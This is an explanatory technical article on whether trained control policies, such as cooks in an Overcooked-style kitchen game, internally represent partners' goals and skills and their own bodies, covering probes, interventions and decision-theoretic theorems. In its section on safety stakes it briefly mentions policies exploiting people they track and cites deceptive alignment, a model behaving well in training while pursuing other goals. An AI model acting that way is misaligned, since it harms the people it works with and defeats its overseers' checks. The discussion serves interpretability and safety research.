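# How trained control policies represent other agents and their own bodies

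## Policies, hidden states and what counts as representing an agent or a body

A control policy is a trained neural network that computes an agent's next action from what the agent observes and anything it remembers. Such policies play video games, move simulated animals, drive cars and operate robot arms. Designers usually train them on a narrow signal, such as a score or a set of recorded examples, often without instructing them to track other agents or the body they control. A policy may still come to hold such information in its internal activity because the information helps it score well or copy the examples accurately. Whether a given policy does so has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as evidence.

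The example here is a simple kitchen game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted from the video game *Overcooked* in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both of them 20 points. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the tile in front of it. The five original layouts range from a cramped room, where the cooks easily collide, to a divided kitchen where neither can serve a dish alone. *NestRL* (2026) still describes the game as a standard benchmark for cooperation between humans and AI. Researchers study the network of one cook, called the ego agent. The other cook, called the partner, shares the ego agent's task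 and reward.

### How a policy acts and learns

At timestep t the ego agent receives an observation oₜ, a list of numbers that encodes where the cooks, onions, dishes and pots are. The policy, written π, assigns a probability to each of the six possible actions, and the agent takes one of them. The kitchen then changes, and the agent receives a reward rₜ, which is zero at most timesteps and 20 when a soup is served.

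Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the objective as maximising the expected sum of rewards. Many systems also discount later rewards, so training maximises the average of Σ γᵗrₜ, with γ slightly below 1. This sum has no term for the partner, which affects it only by changing how many soups the pair delivers.

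The main alternative is to learn from demonstrations. Imitation learning takes its signal from the difference between the agent's behaviour and an expert's (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded pair of observation and action as a classification problem, in which the network predicts which of the six actions the human chose in that state of the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between humans for each layout and trained cloned players on them. If the humans adjusted their moves to their partners, a network that copies them well may also pick up whatever they were adjusting to.

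The same experiments illustrate why tracking a partner matters. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves, or with a population of similar agents, scored very well together and much worse with a cloned human. Carroll and colleagues describe a typical failure, in which the human stands near a finished soup and is about to fetch a dish for it. The efficient plan would have the human add an onion to the other pot while the agent delivers the soup. An agent that expects its partner to play efficiently also goes to fetch a dish, so both do the same task.

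Policies also differ in whether they have a memory. A feed-forward network computes its action from the current observation only. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one timestep to the next, updates it as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and chooses its action from the result, π(aₜ | hₜ). The term hidden state also covers a feed-forward network's internal numbers, which are computed afresh from each observation. Memory matters because a single view of the kitchen shows where the partner stands but little about how fast it works. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game in which the partner's speed at each job is a hidden trait.

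A feature is a direction, unit or pattern in the hidden state that varies with some property of the world. Directions matter because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that a feature affect behaviour. The looser definition is more convenient for control policies because whether a feature affects behaviour is often in dispute.

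### What there is to track

A policy can "model its partner" or have information about its own body in several senses, some of which require much more of the network than others.

| Property | In the kitchen game | What the policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's position | The tile the partner stands on | One observation |
| Partner's current action | Putting an onion in the pot | One or two observations |
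| Partner's goal | Serving the next soup | An inference from the partner's path |
| Partner's skill | How quickly it prepares onions | Memory over many timesteps |
| Partner's belief | It takes a full pot for an empty one | A record of what the partner has seen |
| Own location | The ego agent's tile | One observation, or memory of its own moves |
| Own posture | The way it faces; in a robot, the joint angles | Sensing of its own body (proprioception) |
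| Own physical limits | One tile per timestep; in a robot, reach and strength | Experience in training, or trial and error |
| Own intended action | The errand it will run next | Its own earlier computation |

These properties are easy to confuse because they are usually correlated, so a convincing study needs situations in which the correlation doesn't hold. A partner walking towards the dishes usually has the goal of serving, so a feature that seems to track the goal may track only the direction of travel. A partner's belief about the pot normally matches the pot's actual state, and a researcher can tell the two apart only in games where the partner is mistaken. If the ego agent has decided to fetch onions, the partner will probably serve, so a feature that appears to encode the partner's goal might instead encode the ego agent's intention.

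This question matters for safety because a policy that tracks people can use the information to help, avoid or exploit them, and its behaviour alone may not show which. A robot that slows down near a tired worker may be tracking the worker's fatigue or its own distance from any moving object, and policies that track these two things would behave differently only when a tired person stands still. A policy that can estimate a person's skill or goal also has the information it needs to exploit a weakness, if its reward ever favours that. Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals.

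### Three tests of representation

Researchers who say that a policy "represents" its partner may have any of three findings in mind, and the findings differ in strength:

- **Decoding.** A simple classifier can read the property from the hidden state.
- **Comparison with the observation.** The classifier reads the property better from the hidden state than from the raw observation.
- **Intervention.** Changing the feature changes behaviour in the way that a change in the property would.

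Philosophers and neuroscientists make similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish internal states that merely carry information, states that hold useful information in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Their example of a poor format is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much more processing by the brain before a simple readout could recover it. Successful decoding shows little on its own because, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, almost everything correlates with almost everything else in some way. The paper therefore also requires that a representation play a causal role in behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. In the kitchen, for example, a hidden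 state might register a slow partner as fast, and the ego agent would then leave the partner too much to do.

Passing a stricter test does not always mean passing the weaker ones. The observation already contains the partner's position, so decoding it from the hidden state can hardly be more accurate than decoding it from the observation, even though the policy may depend on that position at every step. The comparison is more informative for the partner's skill and goals, which no single observation shows.

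### Linear probes and their controls

The usual instrument for decoding is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to hidden states after the policy has finished training. Suppose the property is which of three errands the partner is on: fetching an onion, fetching a dish or delivering soup. The probe computes

class probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row per errand, and b holds one constant per errand. Each row of W gives a direction in the hidden state, and Wh + b gives a score for each errand. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. With a hidden state of 128 numbers, the probe has 387 adjustable values. Researchers collect hidden states from many games, label each with what the partner was doing, and adjust W and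 b to reduce the prediction error while the policy's own weights stay fixed. For a quantity such as speed, they can drop the softmax and fit a linear regression.

Researchers keep the probe simple because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in a summary of the literature, a sufficiently flexible classifier can recover any property that is computable from the network's input. When it does, the classifier has computed the property itself. But when a linear probe fails, that shows only that the property is not linearly readable where the researchers looked.

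Probe results should be reported as held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on games not used to fit the probe. All timesteps from a game should go in the same set, either training or test, because neighbouring timesteps are nearly identical and separating them would leak the answer. Mon-Williams and colleagues, for example, fitted their probes on 16 of every 20 runs with a given partner and tested them on the other four. Even a high held-out accuracy means little without a comparison, and four controls are standard.

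When three errands are equally common, chance accuracy is 33%. If some are more common than others, a probe can score far higher by always naming the most common one. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, had this problem in a game where three agents had to cover three landmarks. One agent took the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so always guessing that landmark was almost always right. They removed the imbalance by switching to a training scheme that shuffled the order of the agents. Another remedy is to use a score that weights each class equally, such as macro F1.

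An untrained network with the policy's architecture and random weights still mixes its inputs and, if it is recurrent, retains traces of past ones. A probe may do quite well on it, so only the trained policy's margin above that result reflects what the policy learned. That margin can be zero. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on one layer of the language model ELMo predicted parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on a random representation.

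**Shuffled labels.** Hewitt and Liang proposed giving the probe a control task with random answers, which it can learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and by that measure the ELMo layer scored well above the random representation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result on a task with two equally likely answers. Probes with shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. However, accuracy on the control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it fell substantially when an untrained model replaced the trained one.

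The second test uses a **probe on the observation** as its control. Matiisen and colleagues predicted another agent's final landmark from the first hidden layer with 50–70% accuracy, which was better than from the observation. Their networks had no memory, so the hidden layer could not contain anything missing from the observation. The network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear probe could read. A recurrent policy's hidden state draws on the whole game so far, while the observation covers a single moment, so an advantage for the hidden state may only reflect stored past frames. A fairer baseline would give the observation probe those frames too.

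### Changing the hidden state

To establish that a policy uses the information a probe decodes, researchers have to intervene on the network while it runs, because no probe can establish this, however well controlled.

Ablation removes chosen units or directions to see what behaviour is lost. Removing a direction w from the hidden state h means subtracting the part of h that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If the behaviour survives, the policy may still hold the same information elsewhere.

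Steering changes the hidden state from h to h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the change. The direction can be a row of a probe's weights, though the policy may use a different direction. It can also be the difference between the average hidden states in two conditions, such as games with fast partners and games with slow ones.

A sparse autoencoder helps when nobody knows in advance which properties to look for. This separate network encodes each hidden state h as a few active features z from a large learned dictionary, then uses them to compute a reconstruction ĥ. It is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ sets how strongly the penalty favours few features.

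An intervention is evidence that a policy uses a representation only if behaviour changes in the matching way. If steering pushes the ego agent's hidden state towards "this partner serves slowly", the agent should take over more of the serving. If it starts walking into walls instead, the experiment shows only that large disturbances damage a network.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied all three tests to one policy in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. They looked for two properties of the agent itself, each defined for every square. The first, its intended movement, is the direction from which it will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. The second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Probes with only 160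 parameters, each reading the part of the hidden state that corresponds to a single square, predicted both properties on new levels far better than probes on the raw observation did.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. During play they added the probe's "never" direction at squares along the short route and a directional push at the start of the long one, and counted a success only when the agent solved the level by the long route. For the agent's own movement this worked in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, while random directions of similar size worked in 28–34%. Redirecting a box was harder, with success in 56–81% of cases against 4–32% for random directions. The random figures varied widely from one set of directions to the next, and the comparison with them is necessary because random directions sometimes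 succeeded about a third of the time.

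## Theory: when training rewards a policy for tracking an agent or a body

Training on reward pushes a policy to track a partner only if tracking leads to better actions. Decision theory makes this condition exact, and it applies equally to hidden facts about the policy's own body. Several theorems show that good performance alone implies an internal model of the world, though they establish less about agents and bodies than the papers' titles suggest.

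### What an optimal memory must keep

The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each next state, the probability Z(o | s) of each observation in a given state, a reward, and a starting distribution over states. The agent receives observations but never the state. In the kitchen game, the hidden part of the state is the partner's skill. Mon-Williams and colleagues draw a new skill for every game and train the ego agent only on the shared reward.

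The ego agent can base its action only on its history of observations and actions. The belief state b condenses that history into a probability for each possible state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the next state, the factor Z corrects that prediction using the observation, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one. As *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains in its summary of the theory, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the decision, so an agent that remembers only its belief can still act optimally.

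Suppose a partner is equally likely to be good at task 1, preparing onions, or at task 2, serving soup. A partner who is good at task 1 prepares an onion quickly two times in three, and a partner who is good at task 2 does so one time in three. Each quick onion then doubles the odds that the partner is good at task 1, and each slow one halves them. If there have been two more quick onions than slow ones, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The difference between the two counts is a sufficient statistic for the partner's skill, so the order of the onions doesn't matter.

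A policy can act optimally on a belief, but showing that it must hold one takes a further argument. Part of that argument is that an optimal policy's memory must differ between any two histories that end in the same observation but call for different actions. If its memory were the same after both, the policy would behave the same way after both, and so fall short of the optimum after at least one. The same applies to histories whose differences matter only later. For example, leads of one and four both favour task 1 now, but after three more slow onions, the history with a lead of one would favour task 2 and the history with a lead of four would still favour task 1.

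By this argument, a policy's memory need not distinguish between histories that never require different actions. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) expresses this in terms of regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. Uncertainty about the hidden state causes regret when the states that the history leaves possible have conflicting best actions, but not when one action is best in all of them. Reward therefore favours tracking a hidden property when the best action depends on it and past observations carry evidence about it, and favours keeping only the evidence that can change an action.

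The same holds for a body. Sensors measure a robot arm's joint angles at every timestep, so the policy doesn't need to remember them. No sensor measures the weight of a box in the gripper, but the weight affects how far the arm moves for a given motor command. An optimal policy has to retain some evidence about the weight if the right force depends on it, but not if the motors are so strong that one command lifts every box.

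In behaviour cloning, the memory must instead keep whatever information predicts the demonstrator's action, even if it doesn't help earn reward. For example, if human cooks needlessly hesitate near clumsy partners, a policy that copies them accurately must also track how clumsy a partner is.

### What knowledge of the partner is worth

Now suppose the ego agent decides which task the partner works on. The right assignment yields 10 soups a game and the wrong one yields 4. Giving every partner the same task averages ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 soups, while full knowledge of the partner yields 10. A guess that is right with probability p averages 4 + 6p soups, so one that is right 80% of the time averages 8.8. Compared with giving every partner the same task, full knowledge adds 3 soups a game and the 80% guess adds 1.8. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information.

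Learning about the partner's skill has no value if the ego agent cannot assign tasks and nothing else it does should depend on that skill. The kitchen then averages 7 soups regardless of how much the ego agent has learned about its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues use the term "collaborative pressure" for tasks in which the best policy depends on the partner's traits, and one of their experiments removes the ego agent's control over the partner.

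TheValue of inferring a partner's skill also depends on the mix of partners. If 90% of partners are good at task 1, always assigning task 1 averages 9.4 soups, which leaves at most 0.6 to gain. Evidence that is right 80% of the time then doesn't improve the choice. Even when it points to task 2, the chance that the partner is good at task 2 is only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, so task 1 remains the better choice. An agent that always trains with the same partner has no reason to infer that partner's skill.

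The available actions also determine how precise the memory must be. With two assignments, the ego agent only needs to know whether its belief is above or below 50% when it acts. Suppose it can also split both tasks evenly, which always yields 8 soups. Assigning the partner to its likelier strength is then better only if 4 + 6p exceeds 8, that is, if p is above two thirds, so the ego agent must distinguish strong evidence from weak.

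These figures describe what an optimal policy would gain, but training may not find that policy. If output varies by several soups from game to game by chance alone, a learner could settle on the fixed assignment because the advantage of any alternative is hard to detect.

### A rival that needs no partner model

A policy can score well with varied partners without tracking them if it follows a simpler rule, such as switching the assignment when output falls. For example, a game might have ten periods, in which the right assignment yields one soup per period and the wrong one an average of 0.4. The ego agent starts with a random assignment and switches after any period in which output is below 0.7. If output is steady enough for this threshold to separate the two assignments, the agent makes 10 soups in the half of its games that start with the right assignment and 9.4 in the other half.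 Its average of 9.7 is well above the 8.8 from a single good guess that it never revises.

The general distinction is an old one in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contrasts error-controlled regulation, which reacts once the outcome has gone wrong, with cause-controlled regulation, which reacts to a disturbance before it affects the outcome. A centre in a cow's brain raises heat production after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin also detect icy air and trigger the same response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby considered error control inferior because it can act only after some error has occurred. The switching rule is error-controlled, whereas a policy that judges partners by how they work is cause-controlled.

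The rule can also mislead researchers who use probes. After the first period, the current assignment matches the partner's strength, so a probe that only reads the assignment from the hidden state will predict the partner's skill almost perfectly. Swapping the partner mid-game does not show whether a policy tracks the partner's skill or only follows the rule, because both kinds of policy eventually change the assignment.

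A better test lets the ego agent watch the partner work before any soup can be served, then records the first assignment the ego agent chooses. A policy that tracks skill should choose correctly more often than chance, while the switching rule will be right half the time because there is no output yet for it to use. A second test lowers output for a reason unrelated to the partner, such as closing one of the pots. The switching rule will then change the assignment, but a policy that tracks the partner's speed should keep it. Success in the first test is more informative than failure, because a policy that tracks skill might still fail if its training never included such a watching phase.

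For bodies, it is harder to distinguish representation from simple error correction. A controller that pushes harder whenever the arm lags can start without an estimate of the box's weight. But if it adds up the remaining error over time, as many industrial controllers do, the total settles at a value that reflects the force needed to hold the box. A probe could read the weight from that total, and changing the total would change the force, so by the tests of decoding and intervention, the controller has acquired a representation of the weight.

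### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that successful control requires a model of the system being controlled. In their setup, the system's state S and a regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. They defined success as minimizing the outcome's entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is small when nearly the same outcome occurs every time. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator's response R is a function of the system's state S.

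The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the response whose outcome is more common makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and keeping just one response per state does not change the outcomes.

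Here, "model" means only that the regulator has one fixed response for each state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that responds identically to every state meets this definition. Thobani (2024) concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the theorem is no evidence that internal models are necessary, because the definition covers systems that don't use one. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success for the kitchen, because an ego agent can reach the lowest possible entropy by blocking the serving area in every game, which keeps output at exactly zero. The proof also lets the regulator respond to the state directly, so it has no bearing on a hidden trait. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and described those as unnecessarily complex.

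Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repaired the argument in stages. He replaced low entropy with high expected utility and gave the regulator data X about the system instead of its state. The simplest optimal response is then a function of the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the data. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this intermediate version to noisy outcomes. But the intermediate version shows only that the regulator behaves as if it computed the posterior first.

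Wentworth split the information into two rounds to get an actual internal model. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and then receives Y, which determines the decision problem it faces. In the kitchen, X could be the partner's work so far and Y the next recipe. Wentworth assumed that the regulator acts optimally, that M holds as little information as optimal action allows, and that the possible problems are varied enough that any two different posteriors require different behaviour for at least one value of Y. Under these conditions M must be equivalent to the posterior. M has to differ whenever the posterior differs, because otherwise the regulator would fail on some problem. Data that lead to the same posterior never require different behaviour, so a minimal M is the same for all of them.

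This is close to the basic condition above, but the later problems must also be varied enough that every difference in belief matters. Minimality is the least realistic assumption for trained policies, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't penalize a network for storing useless information. Its memory may therefore contain far more than the posterior. The richness condition is also demanding. For example, in a kitchen with two possible assignments and no further evidence to come, a policy needs only one bit of memory.

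### World models from capable behaviour

More recent theorems assume that an agent makes good decisions and recover a model of its environment from its choices. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes good decisions after many changes to its environment, without retraining. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The agent is told what has changed, and the theorem covers all random mixtures of changes to single variables, such as fixing or shifting a variable's value.

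An observer who sees the optimal decisions under all these changes can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. The proof works by mixing a change that favours one decision with a change that favours another, and varying the proportions until the best decision switches. At that point the two decisions have equal expected payoffs, which gives an equation linking the known payoffs to the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the whole model, apart from exceptional cases such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

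The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment the payoff depends on. That excludes the kitchen game, where assigning the partner a task changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but did not prove it.

Richens and colleagues dealt with agents that do act on their environment. They assumed a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent takes a goal as input and achieves any sequence of up to n subgoals with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

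√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound is 0.10 if the agent succeeds as often as the best possible agent, and rises only to 0.14 if it succeeds half as often.

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a partner beside the pot is to add its onion at the next timestep. The observer asks the ego agent to bring about this situation 20 times and to commit, with its first action, to one of two results: the partner adds the onion at most r times, or more than r times. As r rises, a competent agent switches from the second result to the first near the middle of the distribution of the number of times the partner adds the onion. If it switches at about 14, the probability is about 14/20, or 0.7. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the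 recovered model fell as the agents mastered longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise.

The theorem requires long-range goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with the next state can be optimal even if its choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Most policies trained on one game or task are also far from the theorem's general agent because they don't accept arbitrary goals. For example, a policy trained only to make soup can't be told to pursue something else. The theorem shows how to recover a model from the policy's choices, but not whether the policy uses a model to plan or where in the network's activity one might be.

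### Hidden traits and other learners

Full observation is the most serious restriction for partner modelling, because the traits being modelled are hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this restriction and also allowed policies that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The result is weaker than it sounds because its goals refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. In the proof, the optimal policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The kitchen game is closer to that case, since its reward depends on soups that the ego agent can see.

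Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to a general proof of the basic condition. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Suppose its memory is identical after two histories that end in the same observation, but the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. Whatever the agent bets, it will tend to be wrong after one of them. Its average regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success, is at least

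q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

where q is how often such a merged pair coincides with a bet that exposes it. Take a bet that the kitchen will serve a soup soon if the partner works on task 1, with a probability of 0.8 for one kind of partner and 0.2 for the other. Here γ is 0.3, and if every bet exposes the merger, the regret is at least 0.375. This matches a direct calculation: an agent that cannot tell the partners apart wins half its bets, where the best agent wins 80%.

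Nayebi derives a corollary for environments with hidden regimes, meaning background conditions that reverse the right bet. A partner's type is such a regime if the partner's policy is fixed, so the corollary implies that a competent agent's memory must distinguish types wherever they reverse a confident bet. The memory need not hold an accurate probability, because even perfect choices on even bets show only whether each probability is above or below one half. Recovering the probability takes bets against a range of known odds, much as the ego agent had to separate strong evidence from weak when the alternative was a certain 8 soups.

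All these theorems concern a single agent, and no version for several learning agents appears to exist yet. A partner with a fixed policy needs no special treatment, because its traits and memory are part of the hidden state. A partner that learns changes its responses over time, which violates the assumption of fixed transition probabilities. Counting its memory as part of the state restores that assumption but may violate another, because a partner that has learned something may never return to its earlier state.

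Assuming low regret with every possible partner would also be too strong, so a useful theorem for several agents would have to limit the kinds of partner it covers. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that no algorithm can guarantee learning to cooperate with an arbitrary partner in a repeated game, even if the partner always forgives the learner's mistakes.

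### Why a required distinction may not be a readable feature

The theorems constrain which situations a policy must tell apart, but not how its network encodes the difference. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that predictions of other agents may be explicit, or implicit in the way training has adapted a strategy to those agents. Nayebi proves that two competent agents with minimal memories must draw the same distinctions on the same tasks, though their internal codes for those distinctions can differ by an arbitrary relabelling. Reward alone does not require a separate, readable partner model, but designers can add a training objective that does.

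A small change to the kitchen shows how a linear probe could miss information that the policy uses. Suppose task 1 is on the left in half of the kitchens and on the right in the others, and the ego agent directs its partner left or right. The ego agent can act perfectly by remembering only which way to send its partner. Across all kitchens, that memory is uncorrelated with the partner's skill. The memory and the layout together determine the skill, but not linearly, so a linear probe given both may still perform at chance.

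The theorems also do not separate the agent's body from the rest of the world. They treat joint angles, motor strength and the weight of a box as parts of one state. A weak motor and a heavy box both require more force, so a policy that lifts one box per episode can use a single feature for both. Training rewards a separate feature for the arm's own strength only when the task requires the policy to distinguish the two, for instance when the robot puts down the heavy box and has to pick up a light one.

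## Decoding studies: reading other agents' goals from a policy's activity

The theorems show that a competent policy must tell certain situations apart, but they don't establish whether a probe could read the difference from its activity. In 2018, Matiisen and colleagues tested whether networks trained only to coordinate with partners come to represent the partners' goals, and concluded that they do. Their probes scored well above chance, but part of that score could have come from the agent's own goal and much of the rest from the partners' positions.

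### Three agents and three landmarks

Three agents move around a flat area and try to cover three landmarks, one each. The reward falls as the landmarks get further from their nearest agents, and with every collision. At each of 25 timesteps, an agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the three landmarks and its two partners relative to itself. The observation leaves out the partners' velocities and the networks have no memory, so an agent can judge where a partner is going only from the partner's current position.

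Each policy has two hidden layers of 128 units, and its output sets the agent's acceleration. During training, each agent also has a second network, the critic, which receives the observations and actions of all three agents and estimates how good the agent's action was. The critic isn't used after training, but through it, information about partners shapes the policy in ways that aren't apparent from the policy's own 14 inputs.

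After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues froze the networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes. They fitted a separate linear probe for each timestep to predict which landmark a given partner would be covering at the end of the episode. Probes on the first hidden layer were 50–70% accurate. In the extended 2022 journal version, they report accuracy of 55–80%, rising over the episode, while probes on the observation and on the agent's actions stayed close to the 33% expected by chance.

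The observation probably does so badly for a geometric reason. Suppose partners tend to go to the nearest landmark. The squared distance between a partner at p and a landmark at l is

‖p − l‖² = ‖p‖² − 2p·l + ‖l‖²

Comparing the distances to two landmarks requires squares and products of coordinates, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of coordinates. The hidden units can supply an approximation because each one outputs zero when its weighted sum of inputs is negative, which makes the layer nonlinear. Matiisen and colleagues suggest the nearest-landmark rule to explain why the probes beat chance at the first timestep, before any agent's movement could reveal its goal.

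Accuracy was lower in the second hidden layer, which they attribute to that layer's focus on choosing an action. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a six-layer network trained to predict sequences of goal-directed behaviour. Linear probes could decode the hidden subgoals behind the behaviour from layers deep in the network, but once training had passed 100,000 steps, their accuracy fell close to the output. A probe on the last layer alone could therefore miss a goal that is easy to decode from earlier layers.

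### Landmark habits and partners that never adapt

The original training scheme gave the agents fixed habits, which show up in the episodes where each landmark ended with exactly one agent. These episodes made up 48% of the total in the run that Matiisen and colleagues describe in detail. They also paired each agent with two scripted partners that always went straight to their own landmarks, leaving one landmark free. They called these partners "Sheldons", after a television character who insists on his own spot on the couch.

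| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: usual choice | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 1: success when only this landmark is free | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2: usual choice | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2: success when only this landmark is free | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3: usual choice | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Agent 3: success when only this landmark is free | 5% | 2% | 78% |

Agent 3 succeeded 78% of the time when landmark 3, its favourite, was free and almost never otherwise. It did not need to respond to its partners during training, because they left landmark 3 to it. Agents 1 and 2 had to divide the other two landmarks between them, and agent 1 seems to have responded to its partners. It covered landmark 2 in 42% of the episodes where only that landmark was free, compared with its usual 25%.

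Habits of this kind can form because each partner's data always occupy the same places in the observation. A network can learn, for example, that the partner in the last two slots goes to landmark 3. The shuffled order used for the main decoding results prevents this but lowers performance. Matiisen and colleagues found that agents with shuffled observations, when playing with each other, covered all three landmarks in 43% of episodes, down from an average of 55% with the original scheme.

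With scripted partners, the ranking reversed, and shuffled agents averaged 40% while the originals averaged 31%. A policy that ignores its partners can average at most about 33% on this test, since it ends each episode on one landmark and each of the three is the free one equally often. The original agents' average is what habit alone would give, while the shuffled agents must have been responding to their partners. But avoiding occupied landmarks would be enough to beat 33%, since a scripted partner soon sits on its landmark. Another remedy, training an ensemble of several policies per agent, left the habits in place and averaged 30%.

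### What an agent's own target gives away

When the paper went to a journal, a reviewer called the claim about intentions a very big one and asked for more justification. Matiisen and colleagues responded with cross-validation and a significance test against 33% chance. Nearly all the hidden-layer results passed the test easily, but 33% is the wrong baseline.

Agents that cooperate successfully spread out. If all three end on different landmarks and one is heading for landmark 1, each partner must be heading for one of the other two, so a guess between them is right half the time. The agent's hidden layer contains its own target, which the probes generally predicted better than the other agents' targets. A linear probe for a partner's landmark would therefore reach 50% accuracy with no information about the partner if it gave a low score to the agent's own target.

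Full coverage happened in only 43% of the shuffled agents' episodes, so the figure needs adjusting. Let f be the share of episodes with full coverage, and suppose that in all the others the partner's landmark is unrelated to the agent's own. The accuracy available from the agent's own target is then

f × ½ + (1 − f) × ⅓ = ⅓ + f/6

which is about 40% when f is 0.43. The true figure is probably higher. An episode usually failed because one agent didn't reach its landmark, and in many of those episodes the three may still have been heading for different places. The journal version's probes also used only episodes in which each partner ended on exactly one landmark, which would tend to raise f. Pulling the other way, a probe may misread the agent's own target, particularly early on. If it identified that target 80% of the time, the figure for full coverage would fall from 50% to 45%.

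A fair baseline is therefore around 40–50%. This accounts for much of the apparent success at the low end of the reported range, but not for accuracies of 70% or 80%. For those, the hidden layer must contain some information about the partner, though it could be as simple as which landmark the partner is closest to. Matiisen and colleagues note that an agent only has to infer whether its own landmark will be free, not where each of the others will go, and the decision theory predicts this kind of simplification.

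The simplest way to control for the agent's own target is to hold it fixed. The probe uses only episodes with full coverage in which the agent ended on landmark 1, and it predicts whether a given partner ended on landmark 2 or 3. Chance accuracy is 50% if the two are equally common, and the agent's final target can't improve on that because it is the same in every episode. Repeating this for each of the other two landmarks uses all the fully covered episodes.

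Information theory gives the same control in a more general form. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y on average, and the conditional version I(X; Y | Z) counts only what X adds once Z is known. If a partner is equally likely to take any of three landmarks, its target carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Under full coverage the agent's own target supplies 0.58 of them, leaving one bit that has to come from elsewhere. The quantity to report is

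I(h; partner's target | own target)

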